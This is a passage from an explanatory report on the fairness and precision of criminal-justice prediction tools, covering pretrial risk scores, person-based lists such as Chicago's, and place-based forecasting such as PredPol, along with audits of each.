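4. So p × (a + b) must also be equal. Either the base rates are the same or a + b is zero, which means that every prediction is perfect.

Broward's base rates are 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a and b are both 0.4, the average score would be about 1 percentage point too low for Black defendants and 9 points too high for white defendants. Comparing ratios instead of differences does not avoid the conflict.

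Base rate tracking is a weak test by itself because it uses only averages. The redlining example passes the test, since the average score and the base rate are both 50 percent in each group.

### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong target. All prediction, whether by a judge or a formula, projects the past into the future. As the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry* summarises the point, if the data show that police arrest people of colour more often, an accurate algorithm will predict more arrests for them. Mayson therefore regards three popular remedies as superficial at best: removing inputs that correlate with race, adjusting the algorithm to equalise predictions, and abandoning algorithms.

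Mayson argues that the right response depends on why the records differ. If unequal enforcement has distorted them, the predictions cannot justify coercion. If the risk is real and the tool can assess it reliably, officials should respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. Changing the score would hide the difference in risk without reducing it.

However, support may come too late to protect the next victim, and a judge may have to decide today whether to release someone who is likely to commit serious violence. Mayson's "whenever possible" leaves room for detention in such cases, but the court then needs a threshold, which raises the dispute between Hellman and Long again. The comparison to a mirror also does not fit every tool. In the redlining example, the unequal errors come from the designers' choice of which facts to use, and a better choice would remove those errors.

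Hedden likewise suggests that the best remedy may be to change something other than the algorithm. In Hedden's analogy, a city that charges drivers for using busy roads can cut poor drivers' taxes if the charge hurts them, instead of abandoning it. Hedden admits that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that officials may then have good reason to change or drop a fair algorithm. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely connected to what happens to people.

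### What an auditor would report

Each position implies a different audit.

| Position | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|
| Hellman | Both error rates and their ratio for each group, and whether biased records or past injustice lie behind the base rates |
| Long and Hedden | How often people with each score have the outcome, by group, and the reasons for the threshold |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Whether changing only a person's race would change the result, and how far any gaps follow from base rates |
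| Hu | Calibration in groups defined by more than race |
| Stewart and colleagues | The difference between the average score and the base rate in each group |
| Mayson | What event the tool predicts, how far enforcement distorts the records, and what officials do to people with high scores |

Hellman, Long, Hedden and Lippert-Rasmussen all accept that a gap in error rates can be a sign of unfairness. None of them thinks that a gap alone proves a tool unfair, or that calibration alone proves it fair. They would all want an auditor who found a gap to look for its cause. They disagree about what to do if a gap remains even though the records are sound and the tool uses the best available facts. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks fairness may then favour narrowing the gap, while Long thinks fairness gives no reason to do so.

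## Predicting rare violence from individual scores

The fairness debate is mostly about how a tool's mistakes fall on different groups, but for serious violence the number of mistakes is also a problem. In Broward, about four in five of COMPAS's flags for violence were wrong. When an outcome is rare, far more people can be flagged wrongly than correctly, so most flags are wrong even if the tool ranks people by risk reasonably well.

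### The precision bound

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how informative a flag must be to reach a given positive predictive value. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Let p be the base rate, s the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and q the false positive rate.

1. Correct flags make up s × p of the whole group, and wrong flags make up q × (1 − p).
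2. The PPV is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, or s × p / (s × p + q × (1 − p)).
3. Dividing correct flags by wrong ones gives PPV/(1 − PPV) = s/q × p/(1 − p). Since s/q is the likelihood ratio, a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by that ratio.
4. Rearranging gives the ratio needed for any chosen PPV:

likelihood ratio = PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − p)/p

For a flag that is right half the time, the first term is 1, so the ratio needed is the number of people without the outcome for each person with it. In most places, according to Pollanen, 2 to 5 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before their case ends. At 3 percent, 97 people have no such arrest for every 3 who do, so the flag needs a ratio of about 32.

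Suppose a court scores 10,000 defendants, of whom 300 will be arrested for a violent offense. A tool flags 40 percent of those 300 and 10 percent of the other 9,700, a ratio of 4. It makes 120 correct flags and 970 wrong ones, so its PPV is 11 percent. To reach a PPV of 50 percent with the same 120 correct flags, it could wrongly flag only 120 of the 9,700, or 1.2 percent.

### How informative current flags are

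Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between about 2 and 6. The most direct evidence comes from Broward, where high COMPAS violence scores had a ratio of 4.3. If medium scores also count as flags, the ratio in ProPublica's tables is 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.0 for white defendants. For the PSA, Pollanen relies on a statewide validation in which the tool ranked a person with a new violent arrest above a person without one 64 to 66 percent of the time. That figure isn't enough to determine a likelihood ratio, which also depends on the threshold. A court can raise the ratio by flagging only the very highest scores, but it then misses most of the people who go on to have a violent arrest.

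Pollanen also converts the PPV into a *number needed to detain*, which is 1 divided by the PPV. It estimates how many flagged people a court would have to detain to prevent one of them from committing a violent offence. The last two columns of the table assume a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 50% | Ratio needed for a PPV of 75% | PPV at a ratio of 4 | Number needed to detain |
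|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 31% | 3 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 8% | 13 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 4% | 26 |

The true base rates may be higher than these because courts observe new arrests only among the people they release, and judges try to detain the most dangerous. A higher base rate lowers the ratio a tool needs, so Pollanen's figures would overstate the problem, although he writes that this effect makes his analysis conservative. He answers the objection better by noting that if the base rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16. He also cites a study of bail judges in which releasing defendants on the borderline of detention raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

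Violence that never leads to an arrest has a similar effect. If police arrest only half of the released defendants who commit a violent felony, the base rate for offending is 6 percent rather than 3. A flag with a ratio of 4 would still be right only 20 percent of the time, though the number needed to detain would fall from 9 to 5.

### Why recalibration cannot help

If a tool gives people a 50 percent chance of a violent arrest and only 11 percent of them have one, the developer can recalibrate it by replacing each score with the rate observed at that score. The people who scored 50 percent now score 11 percent, but they still rank above everyone who scored lower before. Any threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same defendants, so s and q, and therefore the likelihood ratio, stay the same.

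Pollanen proves this for any conversion that keeps people in the same order. The proof does not cover a separate conversion for each racial group, which can change how members of one group rank against members of the other. Recalibration is still worth doing, because a judge who reads "11 percent" has better information than one who reads "high risk". Pollanen proposes that any report used in a detention decision state how often the flag is correct. Making the flag more reliable requires a better ranking, which requires better information about defendants or better use of it.

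### Screening a whole population for homicide

Homicide is rarer still. At the 2023 rate of 5.9 victims per 100,000 residents, a tool that screened everyone in the country for the risk of being killed within a year would need a likelihood ratio of about 17,000 for half its flags to be correct. The required ratio is about 4,700 at the Black victimisation rate of 21.3 and about 31,000 at the white rate of 3.2. With a ratio of 100, far beyond that of any court tool, a flag would be correct for about 2 percent of the Black residents flagged and 0.3 percent of the white ones. Even with identical error rates in the two groups, a flag would be more than six times as likely to be correct for a Black resident as for a white one.

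In practice, police and courts screen people they already know rather than a whole country, and base rates among those people can be much higher. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, counted homicide victims in Chicago over the year from March 2013, grouping people by their links to earlier victims. A person had a link if police had arrested them with someone who later died by homicide, or with an associate of that victim. The last column applies the precision bound to each group.

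| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the police department's list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% | 140 |
| Linked to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% | 280 |
| Arrest record but no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% | 3,400 |
| No arrest record | About 2 million | 85 | Under 0.01% | Over 20,000 |

The bound still applies after preselection, because preselection is itself a first flag, and its likelihood ratio multiplies that of any score applied afterwards. Preselection also has false negatives, since a search that began with arrest records could not have found the 85 of the 405 victims who had no arrest record.

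### The surveillance ceiling

Unequal policing can make a flag less reliable for one group even if both groups are violent equally often. Many tools add up items on a person's record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and flag people whose total is high enough. If police arrest members of one group more readily, people in that group who will never be violent collect more of these items, and more of them are flagged. Pollanen calls the resulting limit on precision the *surveillance ceiling*. This problem affects the information used to calculate the score, unlike label bias, which distorts the outcomes an auditor sees.

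In his example, a tool counts ten yes-or-no items, and 3 percent of each group will be violent.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person who will not be violent has a given item | 15% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Share of people who will be violent whom the tool flags | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 4.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% |
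| Number needed to detain | 1.6 | 9.1 |

Each item is a little over twice as common in the more policed group, but false positives are 13 times as common. A person must have many items to cross the threshold, so the differences compound. Pollanen proves that the ratio between the groups' false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of items.

The proof assumes that the base rates are equal, that the tool simply counts items, and that people who will be violent have the same records in both groups. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because closer policing should add items to violent people's records too. When Pollanen accounts for this by raising their chance of having each item from 68 to 75 percent, the gap in PPV shrinks only from about sixfold to fivefold. Even if the tool flagged every violent person in the more policed group, its PPV there would be 17 percent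 at that threshold. A court could raise the threshold for that group to make the flags more reliable, but it would miss more violent people and would have to justify a race-specific rule.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The less policed group in the example has a likelihood ratio of 57, about ten times the best that Pollanen reports for real tools. With a ratio of 6, the PPV would be only 16 percent before any extra policing, so it could not fall nearly as far.

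Pollanen looks for the effect in the Broward data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and their false positive rate for high violence scores was 2.9 times as high. This fits the model, but it would also happen if the extra risk factors reflected a real difference in risk. The likelihood ratios of 1.6 and 2.0 differ in the direction he predicts, but correct scores with a single threshold can also produce that pattern, as in the earlier invented example, where the ratios were 2.3 and 3.0. We therefore cannot tell from the Broward data whether unequal policing reduced precision, or by how much.

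### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

The Chicago list of 426 people was an early test of person-based prediction. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the first model from two numbers, the counts of a person's direct and indirect arrest links to homicide victims over the previous five years. Police headquarters adjusted the resulting list and sent it to district commanders in March 2013, without specific instructions for using it. Most commanders told officers to make more contact with the people named.

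Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with people who were not on it, weighting the second group to match the first on age, arrests and earlier police contact. The listed people were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on only nine arrests, but the police department explained it by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

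If so, the list would have looked more accurate, since an arrest that it prompted could count as a successful prediction. The institute claimed that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version participated in gun violence within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the department nor its outside evaluator tested versions two to five.

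The list also grew far beyond the few hundred people at the top. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the model scored everyone arrested for any offence in the previous four years. Shooting victims with no arrests got no score. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The models counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and all department staff could look up the scores. One commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16 percent as gang members. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

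### Predicting who will be shot

Later work in Chicago got much better results by predicting only victims. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) uses that outcome because police records capture nearly all shooting victims. Most victims go to hospital, and Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds. Arrests are a far poorer measure of who the shooters are, since fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in the city led to an arrest in the early 2010s.

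Researchers trained a model on 20 years of police records, using more than 1,400 facts about each person's arrests, victimisations and associates. They then tested it on 327,181 people with recent police contact, over an 18-month period excluded from the training data. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) became shooting victims, which is 19 times the rate in the test group and 106 times the rate in the whole city.

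Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 23 within the test group, well above Pollanen's range for court tools. The model reached that ratio by flagging very few people. The 83 victims were 2 percent of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago over the period. The flag would need a ratio of about 115 to be right half the time in a group where 0.9 percent become victims.

The model was also calibrated by race, apart from some overestimation for Hispanic people at the highest risk levels, and leaving race out barely changed the results. Police data contain many more Black residents than white ones, but this did not inflate the predictions for Black people, because the outcome did not depend on whom police chose to arrest. Distorted arrest records can still carry information. Without each person's own arrest history, the 4,244 people ranked highest would have included 432 future victims instead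 of 486. But Heller and colleagues note that a model with accurate group averages can still rank individuals wrongly when policing is uneven, which is the kind of damage Pollanen's ceiling describes.

The share of future victims that a list identifies can make the list seem more precise than it is. *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (2020) presents a score that identified 25.8 percent of future shooting victims, compared with 13 percent for a list that police had compiled from intelligence. Adding names to any list can raise this percentage, which does not measure how often a listed person is shot.

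### The UK homicide prediction project

In January 2023 the UK government began studying whether official data could predict who would commit murder. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents about the study and published them in 2025. According to its *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, the Ministry of Justice worked with the Home Office and two police forces, and Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people. The data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, and included markers for mental health, addiction and self-harm that the ministry expected to be strong predictors.

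The ministry disputes part of this account, saying that the project is for research only and uses data on convicted offenders, according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*. It has since renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The documents mention "future operationalisation", so officials had practical use in mind, but that is not evidence that anyone has used the model to make a decision.

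In December 2025 the government published *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, which is probably the report the ministry had promised. The study examines whether new algorithms, or new facts from prison, probation and police data, would improve predictions of serious violence. Its scope is more realistic than the project's original name suggested, because the base rate is higher when the group is preselected, as people on probation are, and when the outcome is serious violence, which is more common than murder.

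### Offering help and detaining people

A common reply to the precision bound is that flags can be worth acting on even if most of them are wrong, depending on the action. Saunders and colleagues think false positives matter little if the response is cheap and harmless, but a great deal if it is invasive. Pollanen likewise limits his argument to detention and similar decisions.

The expected benefits of using scores to offer services justify substantial spending. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a shooting at $2.3 million, based on a survey of what people would pay to prevent one. Halving the risk for the 500 people ranked highest would prevent about 41 shootings, which would justify spending up to $190,900 on each person. Of the 500, 417 would have received help they did not need to prevent a shooting, and the main loss would be that someone else went without it.

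With a PPV of 11 percent, a court needlessly detains eight people for each one who would have been violent, so detention does more good than harm only if preventing that one person's violence outweighs the harm of eight needless detentions. Pollanen compares the 11 percent with "clear and convincing evidence", the standard that federal law sets for finding a defendant dangerous, which judges in one survey put at about 75 percent. He accepts that the comparison is loose, because the standard governs how sure a judge must be that a defendant is dangerous, and a judge could be very sure that someone poses a 20 percent risk. But he also cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which concluded that detention requires a risk substantially above 50 percent. No current flag for violence comes close to that level in an ordinary pretrial population.

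The case for using scores to offer help is also incomplete, because a programme cannot necessarily protect a person at high risk. Heller and colleagues describe READI Chicago, which offered services to men identified by either a closely related model or community outreach workers. The men referred by outreach workers responded better overall, but the fall in serious violence came from those in this group whom the model had also rated as high risk. The model seems to have worked best when combined with the judgment of people who knew the men.

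Using police records to choose whom to help also misses some future shooting victims. A third of Chicago's shooting victims had too little police contact for Heller and colleagues' model to score them, and the 4,244 people it ranked highest included almost no women. Black men were the most likely to be scored, so if the programme works, white, Hispanic and female victims are more likely to miss its benefits.

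Police can also use a list that was drawn up for services. Chicago used its scores to refer people to a programme that offered social support, but people who received one of the programme's warnings could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. A high predicted risk of being shot is not a sound basis for treating someone as a likely shooter, and Heller and colleagues advise against using their predictions to direct policing. READI Chicago gave community organisations only publicly available information about the men and shared nothing about them with the police.

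## Forecasting crime by place

A place forecast ranks squares on a map, rather than individuals, by how much crime to expect during the next shift, and police patrol the highest-ranked squares. People who live in or pass through those squares then meet more police, whatever they have done. This makes racial disparities harder to measure than with a risk score and allows past patrols to influence later forecasts.

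### From incident reports to patrols

The best-documented system is PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its developers published the underlying model, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. The software uses incidents recorded over the previous two to five years to estimate how many crimes to expect in each 500-by-500-foot square, then marks the highest-ranked squares on a map. Officers patrol those squares when they are not answering calls, and new incidents go into the records used for the next forecast.

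The estimate for a square is its usual crime rate plus an "aftershock" from each recent crime there:

expected crimes per day = μ + sum of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since each crime)

Here μ is the usual daily rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a square normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary two days ago adds 0.025 and a burglary 20 days ago adds 0.004, so the estimate rises to 0.049. The square now ranks above one with a usual rate of 0.04 and no recent burglaries.

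Simpler methods can work just as well. In a Pittsburgh experiment, a moving average of each square's past crime captured more crime on average than other models, including the aftershock model.

### Why error rates by race are hard to define

Error rates by race are harder to define for map squares than for defendants, who each have a recorded race and either are or are not arrested again. A square has residents of several races, and many of the people in it at any moment may live elsewhere. An auditor can compare squares in mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods, but the result describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals.

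The outcome is also uncertain. If nobody reports a burglary, the square counts as crime-free, and a forecast that did not flag it appears correct. If officers patrol a flagged square and no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the offender.

Even a correct forecast can burden innocent people. If a burglary takes place in a flagged square, the forecast counts as a true positive even if officers stopped ten innocent people there that afternoon, so the false positive rate for squares doesn't include those stops.

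### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Suppose areas A and B have equal amounts of crime, but the police hold 55 old records from A and 45 from B. Patrols find five crimes a week in total, and only in the areas they visit. The table shows A's share of all records under three arrangements. The correct share is 50 percent.

| A's share of records | Start | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
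| Patrols always go to the area with more records | 55% | 70% | 87% |
| The same, but residents of each area also report five crimes a week | 55% | 62% | 65% |
| Patrols split their time in proportion to the records, with no reports from residents | 55% | 55% | 55% |

In the top row, each week's finds seem to confirm the forecast, and the error grows. In the middle row, residents' reports limit the error, and A's share levels off at two thirds. Splitting patrols in proportion to the records stops the error from growing but never corrects it.

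In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this effect in drug crime in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

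They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across races. In a second simulation, they increased observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and the gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas kept widening.

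These results show what the algorithm does with such records, not what happened in Oakland, where police turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used a version of the department's crime reports, not only arrests. But few drug offences have a victim to report them, so PredPol's objection still limits how far the findings apply to burglary or car theft.

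### When the loop runs away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when such a loop gets out of control. In their model, one officer chooses which of two areas to visit each day by drawing a ball from an urn, with a different colour for each area. Each ball stands for a past record, so an area with more records gets more visits. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that area's colour goes into the urn.

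When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck, and the police never learn that the areas are alike. When the rates differ, the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime, even if a visit finds crime 11 percent of the time there and 10 percent of the time in the other area. This happens because the area with more crime gets a larger share of new records than it has of old ones. If the records start evenly split, the 11 percent area receives 52 percent of the new ones. That raises its share of visits, which raises its share of the next records, and so on.

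The theorem describes the very long run. With rates this close, the other area's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before the 11 percent area had even two thirds of all records. The loop works faster if the rates are further apart or if the system discards old data, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use from Lum and Isaac's study. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with all of them.

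Residents' reports weaken the effect, leaving errors much smaller than a runaway loop would produce. If these reports and crimes found by patrols count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula gives the busier area about 60 percent of patrols in the long run. Paired with a randomly chosen area, the busier area would get about 66 percent instead of the correct 61.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. If police go to one area 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the department should discard 90 percent of the incidents that patrols find in the first and 10 percent of those in the second before making the next forecast. With equal crime rates, patrols would find nine incidents in the first area for every one in the second, and the department would keep 0.9 from each. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol's own algorithm then settled around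 the correct split.

The correction requires records that distinguish incidents officers found from those residents reported, and it leaves residents' reports at full weight. It also assumes that both kinds of incident reflect true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if they don't.

### When victims report crime unequally

PredPol and some of its competitors said they relied on crimes reported by victims, which would avoid much of the feedback from patrols. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether such forecasts could still be biased. The test required local data on unreported crime, which came from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 districts, 5 to 18 percent of people had been victims of a crime in the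 previous six months, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police.

The researchers simulated six years of crime to match those rates, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one aftershock model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. On each of 189 test days, each model picked the 50 squares (about 6 percent of the city) with the highest predicted crime. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 50 times.

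| District | People who were victims | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained on reported crimes missed most of the hot spots in Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims in the city. In another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A moving average produced similar disparities.

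Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. A district average does not show which blocks had the unreported crime. A city would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas to find out.

The simulation did not include race, and its reporting rates are lower than those in the United States, where the direction of the bias could also differ. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. If neighbourhoods follow that pattern, forecasts of assault would send too many patrols to Black areas relative to the true number of assaults. The pattern may differ for other crimes and cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study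 of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, applies one average reporting rate to every neighbourhood and acknowledges that different rates would affect its results and that the direction of the bias could reverse over a longer run.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Simulations depend on assumptions about what officers do. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) instead used arrests from the Los Angeles trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 squares each day. Either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, had chosen the squares, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The table adds up the published counts for Black, Latino and white people, adjusted for an unequal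 number of days in one division.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests anywhere in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41% | 41% |
| Latino share | 45% | 46% |
| White share | 14% | 13% |
| Arrests inside the marked squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black share | 49% | 56% |
| Latino share | 40% | 34% |
| White share | 12% | 10% |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the squares and days when it didn't, either across the divisions or inside the squares. Arrests inside the squares nearly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing squares with more crime, since arrests per reported crime were unchanged in two divisions and fell in the third.

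This is good evidence that the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested in these divisions, but weaker evidence about the squares themselves. Only about 6 percent of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside the squares, so even a large effect there would barely change the division totals. Inside the squares, the Black share of arrests was 7 points higher with the algorithm, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 17. The number of Black people arrested there rose from 82 to 182, and a test of racial shares cannot detect an increase that affects every group at once.

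The trial also compared the algorithm only with human analysts. If both sent officers to the same neighbourhoods because of the same distorted records, the comparison would show no difference. The researchers had no data on stops and searches, and arrests make up about 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, so the study did not measure most of what a resident would experience as extra policing. Brantingham and colleagues consider it improbable that stops rose while arrests did not, but they could not rule it out. PredPol's founders carried out the study, which is a reason to want a replication, though the random assignment makes the result stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

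### PredPol's predictions in 38 jurisdictions

The news site Gizmodo later found predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million of these predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to 2021 and compared them with census data on the people who lived there.

In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area, or not at all. The same was true of most Latino residents in seven jurisdictions and most Black residents in four. The census areas were much larger than PredPol's squares, so the reporters also checked individual blocks where the population had changed little. In about two thirds of those areas, the predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

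The journalist Jesse Singal objects, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, to inferring bias from a higher number of predictions in poorer and Blacker neighbourhoods. His objection is sound on that point. If more burglaries happen in a neighbourhood, an accurate forecast will mark it more often, and residents may want the patrols. The Markup's analysis measures where a burden or benefit would fall, but judging whether the predictions were mistaken requires separate data on crime.

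It is also unclear how much policing followed the predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a PredPol prediction. Nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded to individual predictions.

Two years later, the same newsroom tested the software's accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters had to exclude every square an officer had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied patrol records covering a long enough period. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that less than 0.5% of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield matched a reported crime.

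Crime in one small square during one shift is so rare that even a forecast much better than chance can have a hit rate that low. In a city with 700 squares, two shifts a day and one relevant crime a day, a random guess would be right once in 1,400 attempts, or 0.07 percent of the time. A forecast with a hit rate of half a percent would be seven times better than chance, but an officer sent to those squares would still find nothing on about 199 visits out of 200. To judge the software, a department would need to know whether a plain count of last year's burglaries predicts crime just as well.

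### Who still forecasts in 2026

There is no reliable record of which departments still use place forecasts, and the best national figures are old. In a 2014 survey reported by Motherboard, 38 percent of police departments said they used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to be using it within two to five years. Many seem to have tried it and stopped. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions that The Markup studied, the usable predictions end before its last download, in January 2021. Interest continues, however. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls careful forecasting a natural extension of hot spots policing and recommends that departments confirm that their tools work.

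Federal agencies now also use prediction to pick out vehicles. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that read licence plates and an algorithm that flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), calls the software the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System. Agents can pass a flag to local police, who then stop the driver for something else, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener.

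In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed Border Patrol units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, that analyse financial data. They operate in at least two of CBP's 20 sectors, around Spokane and Laredo, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. In one case, an analyst passed a driver's name to the Montana Highway Patrol because of "financial activity patterns" and an arrest history. An officer stopped the driver, giving an obstructed licence plate as the reason, and authorities later charged the driver with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

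A flagged vehicle is in principle easier to audit than a flagged square, because each search either finds contraband or does not. But the only public figures are anecdotal. A former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A Texas deputy who had searched a flagged car and found nothing said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If one car in 100 carried contraband, an 85 percent success rate would require a likelihood ratio of about 560, while the 10 percent rate implied by the deputy's remark would require 11. The lower rate is far more believable for a judgement based mainly on travel patterns, but neither man was quoting audited records.

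The choice of outcome matters here too. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver at Border Patrol's request, found no contraband and arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him, but the stop would still count as a success if success were measured by arrests.

Outsiders cannot currently check any of this. CBP told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from the Associated Press, and it refuses to describe its data or targeting criteria. The police report gives a traffic offence as the reason for the stop, so even someone with every report from a county could not tell which drivers had been flagged. Senator Markey's office published a letter telling CBP to stop using the technology and explain its policies.

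The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, publishes a list of its AI uses. Law enforcement was the most common purpose in the 2025 edition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). But listing a tool does not audit it, and MeriTalk reports that a separate plate-scanning tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement was in use while its independent evaluation was unfinished.

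### What an audit of places could measure

An auditor could start with *patrol exposure*, the average amount of patrol time in the areas where members of each group live. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders used a similar measure. It estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. An adjusted version narrowed the gap but predicted crime less accurately. PredPol did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

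That dispute shows why exposure has to be compared with crime. In an invented city with two areas, the comparison might look like this:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 800 | 200 |
| White residents | 200 | 800 |
| Patrol minutes per day | 300 | 100 |
| Crimes that victims reported in a year | 150 | 50 |
| All crimes, estimated from a victim survey | 300 | 200 |

Black residents live with an average of 260 minutes of patrol a day, compared with 140 for white residents. North and South both get two minutes of daily patrol per reported crime. But victims in South report only a quarter of crimes, and North gets twice as much patrol per crime as South when crimes are counted by the survey. By the survey measure, Black residents are over-policed relative to need, and victims in South are under-protected.

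Crimes reported by victims are therefore a better, though imperfect, measure than arrests. Few American cities could fill in the last row of the table, because the national victim survey does not publish neighbourhood results. Shootings and homicides are the safest check because they rarely go unrecorded. For other crimes, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An auditor could use unusual patterns to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

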